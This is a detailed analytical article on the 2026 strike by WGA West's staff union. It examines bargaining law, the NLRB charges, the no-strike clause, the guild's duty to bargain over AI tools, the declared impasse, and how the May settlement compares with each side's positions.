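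During the contract talks, the guild offered temporary just cause protection and an arbitration procedure that PNWSU could have used to challenge the two November dismissals, but not the one in April. PNWSU rejected the offer. According to WGAW, PNWSU was still insisting on 11 March that the guild reinstate all three employees.

Two weeks later, Tippy and colleagues proposed a side letter that would send all three dismissals to binding arbitration and give PNWSU ten business days after ratification to demand a hearing in each case. They also conceded that the guild had not needed to give any of the three a verbal warning first. The proposal differed from the guild's earlier offer mainly on the April dismissal. But on 28 April WGAW still listed arbitration of the three cases among the staff union's demands, so the two sides had not settled the issue.

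Arbitration would probably have suited the dismissed employees. An arbitrator would ask whether the guild had just cause, which employers normally have to prove in discipline cases, so an employee could win without any evidence of hostility to the union. But such a win would not have established an unfair labor practice, so it would not have settled what kind of strike this was.

### How the board recognizes surface bargaining

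The Act requires both sides to meet at reasonable times and bargain in good faith, but it does not require either to make a concession. An employer may therefore refuse a demand at every session, provided it is genuinely trying to reach a contract. This is called hard bargaining. Surface bargaining can look similar to the union, but the employer does not intend to reach a contract.

Since negotiators rarely admit to bad faith, the board infers it from their conduct as a whole. In *Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984), it listed signs of bad faith, including delay, unreasonable demands, changes made without bargaining, and withdrawal of agreed terms. The board may consider whether an employer is demanding so much control that employees would be better off with no contract, but it does not decide whether a proposal is generous.

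| Sign of bad faith | Published record at the guild |
|---|---|
| Delay | The guild offered 21 dates for August and September 2025 and attended 21 sessions by 11 March |
| Refusal to move | It improved its terms on pay and arbitration, but barely moved on promotion |
| Withdrawal of agreed terms | No agreed clause disappeared, but staff complained of a reversal on longevity pay |
| Demands for one-sided control | Managers would choose whom to promote, but the union could take dismissals to arbitration |
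| Changes without bargaining | PNWSU alleged them in April, but no details are public |

The pay offers are the clearest evidence that the guild moved in bargaining. By the guild's account, it opened with two annual raises of 3%, or 6.1% compounded. The raises in its January summary come to 9.3%, and those in its March offer to 12.5%. By then the guild had doubled its offer, and about half the increase came before the strike vote.

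The guild's concessions on just cause and on arbitrating written warnings also suggest that it bargained in good faith, because an employer that didn't want a contract would have had little reason to offer either. The guild made some of its concessions only under the pressure of a strike, but strikes are meant to create that pressure, and yielding to it is not a sign of bad faith.

The staff's best evidence concerns how the guild negotiated. Staff had complained since February that managers answered long proposals within minutes. In TheWrap's *WGA West Boosts Offer to Striking Staff Union, but Deal Is Rejected*, they said the two sides had begun to make real progress in March, but managers called the next morning with an ultimatum to drop seniority and job protections. The staff union said the guild then refused to make more counteroffers. An ultimatum on a few issues is lawful if the employer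 has bargained honestly over them. A quick reply could mean that negotiators had not read a proposal, or that they had already rejected the same demand several times.

The complaint about longevity pay came later. According to TheWrap's *WGA West Rejects Counterproposal From Staff Union*, the staff union said that managers had once been willing to base longevity increases on total service, not just service in one position. If so, the guild reversed a position it had signaled but not agreed to.

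The February draft partly supports the staff's complaint about one-sided control, since it gave managers exclusive authority over promotions and transfers. But staff would also have gained guaranteed raises, severance pay and the right to challenge a dismissal, so they would hardly have been better off without the contract. On the published record, this looks like hard bargaining, though that record comes largely from the guild, and the board's investigators could have interviewed the people who attended the negotiations.

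### The three board cases

| Case | Subject | Filed | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31-CA-370832 | Dismissal, probably the one in April 2025 | Probably August 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| 31-CA-381687 | Dismissals, probably the two in November 2025 | By 26 March 2026 | Unconfirmed |
| 31-CA-384279 | Bad-faith bargaining, changes without bargaining, discrimination in working conditions | 3 April 2026 | Dismissal letter of 21 May 2026 |

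In these case numbers, 31 stands for the board's Los Angeles region and CA marks a charge against an employer. The guild has also appeared before the board in its usual role as a union. The case number of NLRB's *Writers Guild of America (West) (Universal Studios)* (2024) contains CB, which marks a charge against a union.

The staff union's proposed side letter links the first two cases to the three dismissed employees but doesn't specify which employees each case concerns. TheWrap reported a charge in August 2025 over the April dismissal. The board numbers its cases in sequence, so that charge probably has the lower case number.

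PNWSU filed the third charge in the seventh week of the strike. The docket, NLRB's *Writers Guild of America West (WGAW)* (2026), lists allegations of bad-faith bargaining, including surface bargaining, and of unilateral changes by the employer, both under the section of the Act on refusal to bargain. It also lists an allegation of changes in working conditions under the section on discrimination against union supporters. The docket does not describe the changes, and surveillance is not among the allegations.

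The dismissal letter is dated 21 May, about two weeks after the two sides reached their tentative agreement. The board did not publish the letter or its reasons. A regional office can dismiss a charge for weak evidence or for other reasons, so the dismissal doesn't prove that the guild bargained in good faith. *Dismissals of Unfair Labor Practice Charges Have Surged Under Trump* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) describes a report finding that the board has dismissed a much larger share of charges under President Trump, but that trend can't explain any single decision.

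PNWSU had 14 days to appeal to the board's general counsel. In mid-June the docket listed no appeal but still showed the case as open. The board warns that its dockets do not list every action, so an appeal is possible but looks unlikely.

If the two sides did agree to arbitrate the dismissals, the board may have put the first two cases on hold, as it often does when a union is already pursuing the same complaint through arbitration. In August 2026, for example, its Atlanta office deferred a charge that the Met, a New York arts institution, had fired a worker over union activity (Schrader, 2026, *Labor board defers charge that The Met fired a worker*). Nothing published shows whether the board put the WGAW cases on hold.

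### The no-strike clause

In its February draft, WGAW proposed barring staff from taking part in "any strike" while the contract was in force. The ban also covered picketing, slowdowns and sympathy strikes, although an individual could still refuse to cross another union's picket line. In return, the guild would not lock employees out. The staff union accepted the ban on lockouts but offered to give up only an "economic or grievance strike", which would have kept its right to strike over unfair labor practices.

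The guild said it wanted to protect important campaigns and events from disruption, and that writers accept an equivalent ban in the MBA. It also worried about when the contract would end, because staff could strike again after that date. In March it objected that the staff union wanted the contract to expire in line with the next studio negotiations, which would let staff strike during them. The staff union's draft later that month would have expired in December 2027 instead.

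WGAW told its members that the exception would permit a strike over anything "the staff deems to be" an unfair labor practice. This overstated what the staff union's clause allowed. If staff struck and the board found no violation, they would have broken the contract, and the guild could have disciplined them or sued. But the guild had a practical point, since a ruling might come a year after a strike had shut down an awards show.

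Tippy and colleagues replied that the guild was insisting on "a permissive subject of bargaining". Under *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), either side may propose a permissive subject, but neither may hold up a contract over it. If the staff union was right, the guild's insistence was an unfair labor practice, which would have strengthened the staff's claim to protection from permanent replacement.

The guild probably had the better argument. The board treats no-strike clauses as a mandatory subject of bargaining, and negotiating one naturally includes deciding which strikes it covers. The Supreme Court has also assumed that a union can give up the right to strike over unfair labor practices. Staff could answer that an employer should not be able to make a contract conditional on their giving up the right to strike over the employer's own violations.

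Even so, the guild's wording might not have given it the full ban it wanted. In *Mastro Plastics v. NLRB* (1956), a union had promised to refrain from "any strike or work stoppage", language very similar to the guild's draft. The Court held that this did not cover a strike against the employer's unfair labor practices, because the union had not clearly given up that right in the contract. But the board later limited the rule to serious violations, and in a later dispute the guild could have pointed out that staff asked for an express exception during negotiations and did not get it.

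In late April, the staff union asked the guild to adopt the no-strike clause from WGAE's contract with its own staff, and the guild refused. The staff union told TheWrap that the May settlement contained a clause that "both parties agree protects concerted activity". Concerted activity is the legal term for employees acting together over working conditions, which can include striking. The phrase suggests a compromise, but it is impossible to tell without the clause's text whether staff may strike over an unfair labor practice before the contract expires.

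### When an employer must bargain over AI

In the AI article, the guild promises to meet "any bargaining obligation" under the Act, so the staff's rights depend on what the Act requires. In *First National Maintenance*, its ruling on partial closures, the Supreme Court also distinguished three kinds of management decision:

- **Decisions with only an indirect effect on jobs**, such as advertising or product design. The employer need not bargain over these.
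- **Decisions about the employment relationship itself**, such as work rules or the order of layoffs. The employer must bargain over the decision.
- **Decisions that directly affect jobs but concern the direction of the business**, such as closing part of it. The employer must bargain over the decision only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business.

Disciplining coordinators based on AI scores would change a work rule, so the guild would have to bargain over the decision. It would probably have no duty to bargain at all over a chatbot that gave writers a new service and left the staff's work unchanged.

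An AI agent that took over residuals claims would be much harder to classify. In *Fibreboard*, the company replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's to cut labor costs, so a union could have offered savings of its own. The Court noted that the company was not changing its basic operation or investing capital, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurring opinion that the ruling did not cover a decision to "invest in labor-saving machinery". Stewart's limit is the guild's best argument, since an AI agent is labor-saving machinery in an obvious sense.

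The staff union could reply that the guild would be paying a supplier each month to process the same claims under the same contracts, and could cancel if the staff found another way to save the money. That differs from building a factory or leaving a line of business. The argument would be strong if the guild mainly wanted to cut payroll, but weaker if it wanted to find underpayments that its staff had no time to look for.

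If the law requires bargaining only over a system's effects, the talks must still happen early enough for the union to have some influence. The remedies also differ. In *Fibreboard*, the Court upheld an order to bring the work back in-house and reinstate the employees with back pay. An employer that fails to bargain over the effects of a layoff typically owes limited back pay, often with a two-week minimum.

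When an employer has a duty to bargain, it must also give the union relevant information on request. This would help fill a gap in the AI article, because the staff union could ask what a new system does and whose work it would change. The staff union would have to act quickly, because a union can lose the right to bargain if it receives proper notice and doesn't ask to bargain.

Staff had some protection even before they had a contract. Once an employer recognizes a union, it generally can't change pay or working conditions until the two sides reach a full agreement or a genuine deadlock. From April 2025, the guild would therefore have taken a legal risk by introducing AI that substantially changed its employees' work.

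### What an employer may do after an impasse

An impasse is the point where both sides have bargained in good faith and more talks would be futile. To decide whether one exists, the board considers the history and length of the talks, the importance of the remaining issues, and what each side believed at the time. An employer can call an offer final at any time, but it may put the offer into effect only after an impasse.

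The guild declared an impasse on 28 April, telling members in a memo that it had been "apparent for some time", according to the entertainment site mxdwn, which quoted the memo from Deadline. The length of the talks and the months-long disagreement over seniority and strikes support this. The staff union denied that there was an impasse. It had just offered to accept WGAE's terms on layoffs and strikes, a substantial move on two of the main issues, and the guild changed its own layoff terms within ten days. A real impasse can end when one side gives way, but the evidence for this one is fairly weak. The guild also could not lawfully have imposed its offer if an unfair labor practice had contributed to the deadlock.

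The guild does not appear to have imposed its offer. If it had done so lawfully, it could have introduced the raises, the new pay scale and the layoff rules. It could not have imposed the no-strike clause, because only the union can give up the right to strike, or arbitration, which also requires agreement. The staff might then have had the AI article's promise to preserve positions without an arbitrator to enforce it.

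The same law would apply to a dispute over a new AI system while the contract is in force. But the guild could not use a deadlock to avoid complying with paragraph E, because an employer needs the union's consent to change a term set by the contract. If the guild refused to bargain at all, the no-strike clause would determine whether staff could walk out or would have to wait for an arbitrator or the board.

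## How the strike ran and how it was settled

Most strikes hurt an employer by stopping its sales, but the guild has little to sell, and writers presumably kept paying dues while its staff were out. The staff therefore needed other ways to apply pressure. They had some chances around the guild's awards show on 8 March, the start of its studio talks on 16 March, and the expiry of the writers' contract on 1 May.

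### The vote and the walkout

The January vote authorized the staff's bargaining committee to call a strike but did not start one. Of the 100 staff who voted, 82% were in favor, or about seven in ten of the whole bargaining unit. The guild replied that it hoped to reach a first contract soon, TheWrap reported. The staff union began raising money in case its members had to go without pay. Its appeal, *Strike & Hardship Fund* (Writers Guild Staff Union, 2026), sought $50,000 and described most of the staff as living "paycheck to paycheck".

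The walkout began at noon on 17 February. Jackie Penn and Phillip Walker, writers and guild captains, heard about it from staff during an information meeting, according to TheWrap. At 1:55 p.m. the guild emailed everyone in the unit to ask whether they intended to work. It barred strikers from its building and computer systems, including their email accounts. The guild told members that it did this for security and had not locked anyone out, since employees who chose to work could regain access.

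The strike affected writers first. The guild closed its headquarters, including the library and the members' lounge, and suspended screenings, panels and committee meetings. It also canceled two meetings that week where writers were going to discuss their priorities for the studio talks. Managers and other employees outside the unit worked from home and watched the guild's inboxes for urgent problems.

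The staff union had not planned to campaign among the writers because it wanted them to concentrate on their own contract, but many came to support the strike anyway. On 24 February writers held a solidarity rally, and about 120 people joined the picket line. Joe Russo, a guild captain, pointed out that the staff process writers' residuals and claims for late pay. CK Kiechel, a strike captain in 2023, wanted the guild to settle with its staff before it negotiated with the studios. "We need to get our house in order," Kiechel told TheWrap.

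The rally is weak evidence of what most writers thought, because the 120 people there included strikers and the guild has thousands of members. But the guild depends on people like Penn and Kiechel to organize writers, and it could not easily dismiss them as outsiders.

### The canceled awards show

The two sides met on 22 February, and the guild improved its offer. The staff expected to resume talks two days later. According to the staff union, managers instead asked for a phone call and said they would not bargain further. They said they would cancel the awards show unless the union accepted their last offer by 27 February. The staff union called this an attempt to "drive a wedge" between staff and writers, TheWrap reported.

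The guild's board canceled the Los Angeles ceremony on 1 March, a week before it was scheduled. WGAW President Michele Mulroney said that the guild, as a labor union, would not ask guests to cross a picket line, according to WGA West's *Writers Guild of America West Cancels Los Angeles Awards Show* (2026). The press release did not mention an ultimatum.

Mulroney's reason was good, since a screenwriters' union could hardly ask its nominees to walk past its own striking employees, and the organizers needed a decision some days in advance. But if the staff union described the phone call accurately, managers also used the deadline to push their offer.

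The cancellation of the Los Angeles ceremony hurt the nominees and honorees most, including the director James Cameron, who was due to receive a screenwriting award. The guild refunded tickets and sponsorships and promised a celebration later in the year. Los Angeles nominees could still buy tickets to the New York ceremony, which WGAE held as planned because its own staff were not on strike. The staff union said it was "saddened" because many of its members took pride in producing the show, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Awards Canceled in LA Over Staffers’ Strike*. The comedian Atsuko Okatsuka, who was due to host, agreed to headline a benefit for the strikers instead.

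The cancellation embarrassed the guild, but it also took away one of the staff's main sources of leverage, the threat of disrupting the show.

### Lost pay and health coverage

The guild spends roughly $9 million a year on the unit's salaries, or about $78,000 per employee. An employee on average pay who stayed out for all 82 days of the strike would have lost around $17,500, and the unit would have lost about $2 million if nobody worked.

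The hardship fund could replace very little of the strikers' lost pay. Donors had given nearly $22,000 by the end of the third day, according to TheWrap, but the unit earns more than that in one working day. The guild did not have to pay the strikers, and it probably saved more than twice the $800,000 it had offered in first-year raises, so the strike put little direct pressure on its budget.

Staff lost their health coverage on 1 April. To stay eligible for the writers' health fund, they had to work 31 hours a week in the previous month, according to Particle.news' *WGA West Striking Staff Lose Health Insurance as PWGA Eligibility Lapses*. Writers qualify by annual earnings, so many kept their coverage throughout the 2023 strike. Staff could continue theirs only under COBRA, a federal law that lets people stay in an employer's health plan, usually at their own expense.

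Missy Brown, a co-chair of the bargaining committee, said staff had learned of the cutoff late the night before. The staff union accused the guild's leaders of trying to break the strike. The hours rule is enough to explain the loss of coverage, and US law generally doesn't require an employer to pay for strikers' health insurance. But the guild could presumably have warned its staff sooner, or offered to pay for a month or two of coverage.

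### Pickets at the studio talks

After the staff union rejected the guild's offer of 11 March, Executive Director Ellen Stutzman told members that the guild would turn its "full attention" to the studios. The staff union complained that Stutzman had not attended the latest session, TheWrap reported.

Staff moved their pickets to the SAG-AFTRA building on 16 March, when the guild began its talks with the AMPTP there. They sometimes stopped members of the writers' negotiating committee from driving in or out of the parking garage, according to a repost of a Variety story, *WGA West Reaches a Deal to End Staff Union Strike*. The writers on the committee had to cross a picket line to bargain for the guild's members, although the staff union had said a month earlier that it would leave writers out of the dispute.

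The staff union tried to settle at this point. On 26 March it published its full contract proposal with a letter that offered Stutzman three choices. The guild could accept the proposal, use it as the basis for negotiating the remaining issues, or agree to enter arbitration within 60 days through the California State Mediation and Conciliation Service. The staff union asked for an answer by the end of Monday, 30 March, TheWrap reported.

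The third choice was a large concession by the staff. The arbitrator would presumably have decided what the contract should contain, not just how to interpret it, so the staff could have lost on all four of their core issues without being able to vote the result down. The guild could have lost too, because an arbitrator would probably have looked closely at WGAE's contract with its staff, which gave them more favorable terms on layoffs and strikes. The guild did not accept the offer.

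On 4 April, five days after the staff union's deadline, the writers reached a tentative agreement with the studios. AP (2026) called the talks "surprisingly smooth and quick". Insiders on both sides told TheWrap that negotiators had wanted to avoid another strike and rescue the writers' health plan, which had lost $122 million over 2023 and 2024. The talks continued despite the pickets because the guild's lead negotiators were executives and managers, who were not on strike.

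There is little sign that the staff strike affected the terms of the studio deal either. The Hollywood Reporter later described the writers' talks as "very chill" and attributed the quiet year to falling employment, the unions' need for health funding and new leaders on both sides, but not to the staff strike, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026). The strike could still have had some influence, because staff had trained strike captains and coordinated picket lines in 2023, and the guild would have struggled to run another writers' strike without them. If the studios noticed this, they had less reason to fear a writers' strike.

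The guild later pointed out that the staff also benefited from the deal they were picketing. They belong to the same health fund as the writers, and the new contract adds $321 million in contributions to that fund.

### Why the strike outlasted the studio deal

When the guild reached its deal with the studios, the staff lost their best deadline for pressing the guild to settle. The guild had completed its most important task of the year without them and had no comparable event coming up. The staff were in their seventh week without pay and had just lost their health coverage.

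The staff nevertheless voted on 17 April to continue the strike. According to a repost of a Deadline story, *WGA West Staff Votes To Stay On Strike*, 85% chose to stay out rather than approach the guild about accepting more or less what it had offered on 11 March. The vote gave managers good reason to doubt that the strike would soon collapse. The guild's headquarters remained closed, and with the studio talks over, its leaders could no longer say they were too busy to negotiate with the staff.

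On 24 April, the day writers ratified their contract, PNWSU asked the guild to meet that Sunday or join it in requesting state mediation. Mediation is much less risky than the arbitration PNWSU had proposed in March, because a mediator helps the two sides look for an agreement but can't impose one. The state's mediation service had recently helped settle a dispute between the Los Angeles school district and its teachers. The guild replied on its strike webpage that mediation "would only give false hope that further movement is possible", TheWrap reported.

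On 28 April the guild declared that its 8 April offer was final and that the two sides were at an impasse. It told members it had taken part in 21 bargaining sessions, the same number it had given in March, so there had been no full session for nearly seven weeks, though the guild's managers and the staff's negotiators had continued to talk less formally.

The guild also said it would not accept the staff union's seniority system, arguing that such a system might work elsewhere but not in an organization with 18 departments whose jobs require different skills. The next day, it rejected a staff counterproposal that would have adopted WGAE's staff terms on layoffs and strikes and based longevity raises on total service.

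### The guild's complaints about the picketing

In its memo of 28 April, the guild also accused strikers of intimidation and violence. It claimed that a PNWSU officer had shoved one of its outside lawyers to keep him out of the SAG-AFTRA building, and that picketers had hit guild staff with signs and called writers "scabs" (Maddaus, 2026, *WGA West Accuses Its Staffers of Violence and Intimidation*).

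The guild said groups of strikers had also gone to Stutzman's home several days in a row, up to five times a day. It called this attempted intimidation "absolutely unacceptable" and said federal labor law did not protect most of the conduct it described.

Deadline's *WGA West Notifies Writers Of Final Offer To Staff Union* reported that Deadline had asked the staff union for comment and that the guild's memo mentioned no disciplinary action. The staff union does not appear to have answered the accusations publicly. The parts of its 29 April memo that TheWrap quoted dealt only with the guild's offer. The lack of a denial doesn't prove the claims, and the guild made them in a message also meant to win writers over to its final offer.

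The claims also differ in seriousness. Writers who crossed the picket line could expect to be called scabs, but a striker who shoved someone or hit them with a sign could lose the right to return to work. The visits to Stutzman's home are harder to judge without knowing what happened there. Staff had complained that Stutzman was missing from the negotiations, which may explain the visits, but repeated visits to a manager's home can be frightening even when they are legal.

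### What moved after the "final" offer

The two sides kept talking in early May and announced a tentative agreement on 8 May. Staff ratified it on 9 May with 89% in favor. The strike lasted 82 days, counting the first and last day.

The table compares the announced settlement with each side's position in late April. The staff union's announcement is the fullest public account of the final terms.

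| Issue | Guild's final offer | Staff union in late April | Announced settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General raises | 4% in January 2026, August 2026 and August 2027 | At least 5% in January 2026 and January 2027 | At least 12% over three years, including 8% in 2026 |
| Minimum salary | $57,000 plus the 4% January raise | $59,737.60 | $57,000, backdated to 11 August 2025 |
| Longevity raises | After 5, 10 and 15 years in a position | Based on total service | After 5, 10 and 15 years in the same position or grade |
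| Layoffs | Performance first, then seniority | WGAE's staff terms | "Seniority provisions" |
| Strikes during the contract | Banned | WGAE's staff terms | A clause that "protects concerted activity" |
| Promotion | Managers choose, with seniority as one factor | Seniority, if able to do the job | Not announced |
| Expiry | 31 July 2028 | December 2027 | Three-year term |
| The three dismissals | No arbitration | Arbitration | Not announced |

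The clearest change was to the layoff terms. TheWrap reported that the deal modified the guild's final offer, including on seniority in layoffs, and the staff union listed seniority first among its gains. The guild may have adopted WGAE's terms, as the staff had asked, or it may only have given seniority more weight when managers compare employees. The announcement doesn't mention a right to displace junior colleagues, which the guild had objected to most.

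The no-strike clause also changed, at least in wording. The guild's final offer had included a complete ban, while the staff union said the new clause protects concerted activity.

There was a smaller change to the longevity raises. The guild's final offer counted years in a position, while the staff union's announcement refers to years in "the same position or grade". An employee with three years in one coordinator job and three in another at the same grade would get no longevity raise under the guild's wording but would qualify for the five-year raise under the announced terms. An employee who moved up a grade would still have to start the count again. The guild also agreed to backdate these raises to 1 January.

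The backdated minimum salary may be another late gain, since the guild did not mention it in its April summary. The guild said first-year raises under its offer would go as high as 38%, almost exactly the increase from the old minimum of $43,000 to the new one of $59,280, so at least one employee was probably still earning the old minimum. Backdating the new minimum to August would give that person around $5,000 for 2025 alone.

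The settlement kept the guild's offer on general raises. The staff union announced raises totaling 12%, including 8% in 2026, which matches the guild's offer of three 4% raises, two of them in 2026. The announced wage scale follows WGAE's model, as the guild had proposed in March. The two sides had agreed on the Labor-Management Committee and the protection of positions from AI before the final offer. The guild had also accepted just cause by then, but the staff union still wanted a 20-day deadline for discipline.

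Promotion was one of the staff's four core issues, but it does not appear among the gains. The staff union would probably have announced a seniority rule if it had won one, so managers most likely kept the right to choose whom to promote.

### Whether the staff union conceded too much

The harshest criticism came from the left in late March, six weeks before the settlement. The World Socialist Web Site, published by a Trotskyist organization called the International Committee of the Fourth International, regularly accuses union leaders of betraying their members. Its article *Writers Guild of America West staff union moves to shut down strike* argued that the staff union's "strike-ending" package began an effort to end the dispute on management's terms. The article called the offer of arbitration "cowardly and reactionary" and complained that the staff union's wage demands differed only slightly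 from the guild's offer. It also contrasted staff pay with Stutzman's, which it put at about $683,000 a year.

The wage complaint did not account for the staff union's pay scale, which would have given some long-serving employees far larger raises than the guild's in the second year. But the prediction about management's terms was largely right on pay. The staff got the general raises the guild had offered on 11 March, after almost two more months without wages.

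An employee on average pay also lost far more in the strike than the improved raises will return. In January, the guild had offered general raises of 2%, 4% and 3%. By July 2028, the final raises will give such an employee roughly $5,000 more than that offer would have, but the employee lost about $17,500 during the strike. This comparison excludes longevity raises, the new pay steps and the carryover of higher salaries into later contracts. The lowest-paid staff did much better. Someone whose salary rose from $43,000 to $59,280 would earn back 82 days of lost pay in about seven months, although the guild had already offered most of that increase before the strike.

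The criticism is weaker on job security. No arbitrator took over the dispute, and the staff union stayed on strike for six more weeks after the article appeared. During that time the guild made concessions on layoffs and strikes, two issues on which it had said there was no middle ground. Employees who feared that managers would use a layoff to remove union supporters may well have valued these concessions more than another percentage point on their salaries.

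The 89% vote suggests that most staff were satisfied enough with the result, though some may have voted yes to avoid more weeks without pay or health coverage.

### The dismissed employees and the expiry date

Neither side mentioned the three dismissed employees when announcing the deal. Ten days earlier, the staff union was still demanding arbitration of their cases. The two sides may have agreed to arbitrate the cases privately, left them to the National Labor Relations Board or dropped the issue. The board dismissed the separate bargaining charge on 21 May, but that decision did not resolve any of the three employees' cases.

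The staff union announced a three-year term without an end date, but the contract probably expires in mid-2028. If the term starts in August 2025, when the staff received their 3% raise and the new minimum salary took effect, it ends at about the same time as the guild's proposed date of 31 July 2028. A three-year term from ratification would last until May 2029, which neither side had proposed in April.

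The staff union originally wanted its contract to line up with the writers' talks with the studios, which it then expected in 2029. The writers' new contract runs until May 2030. A staff contract that ends in July 2028 would keep the two negotiations well apart and leave the staff free to strike again almost two years before the writers' contract expires.
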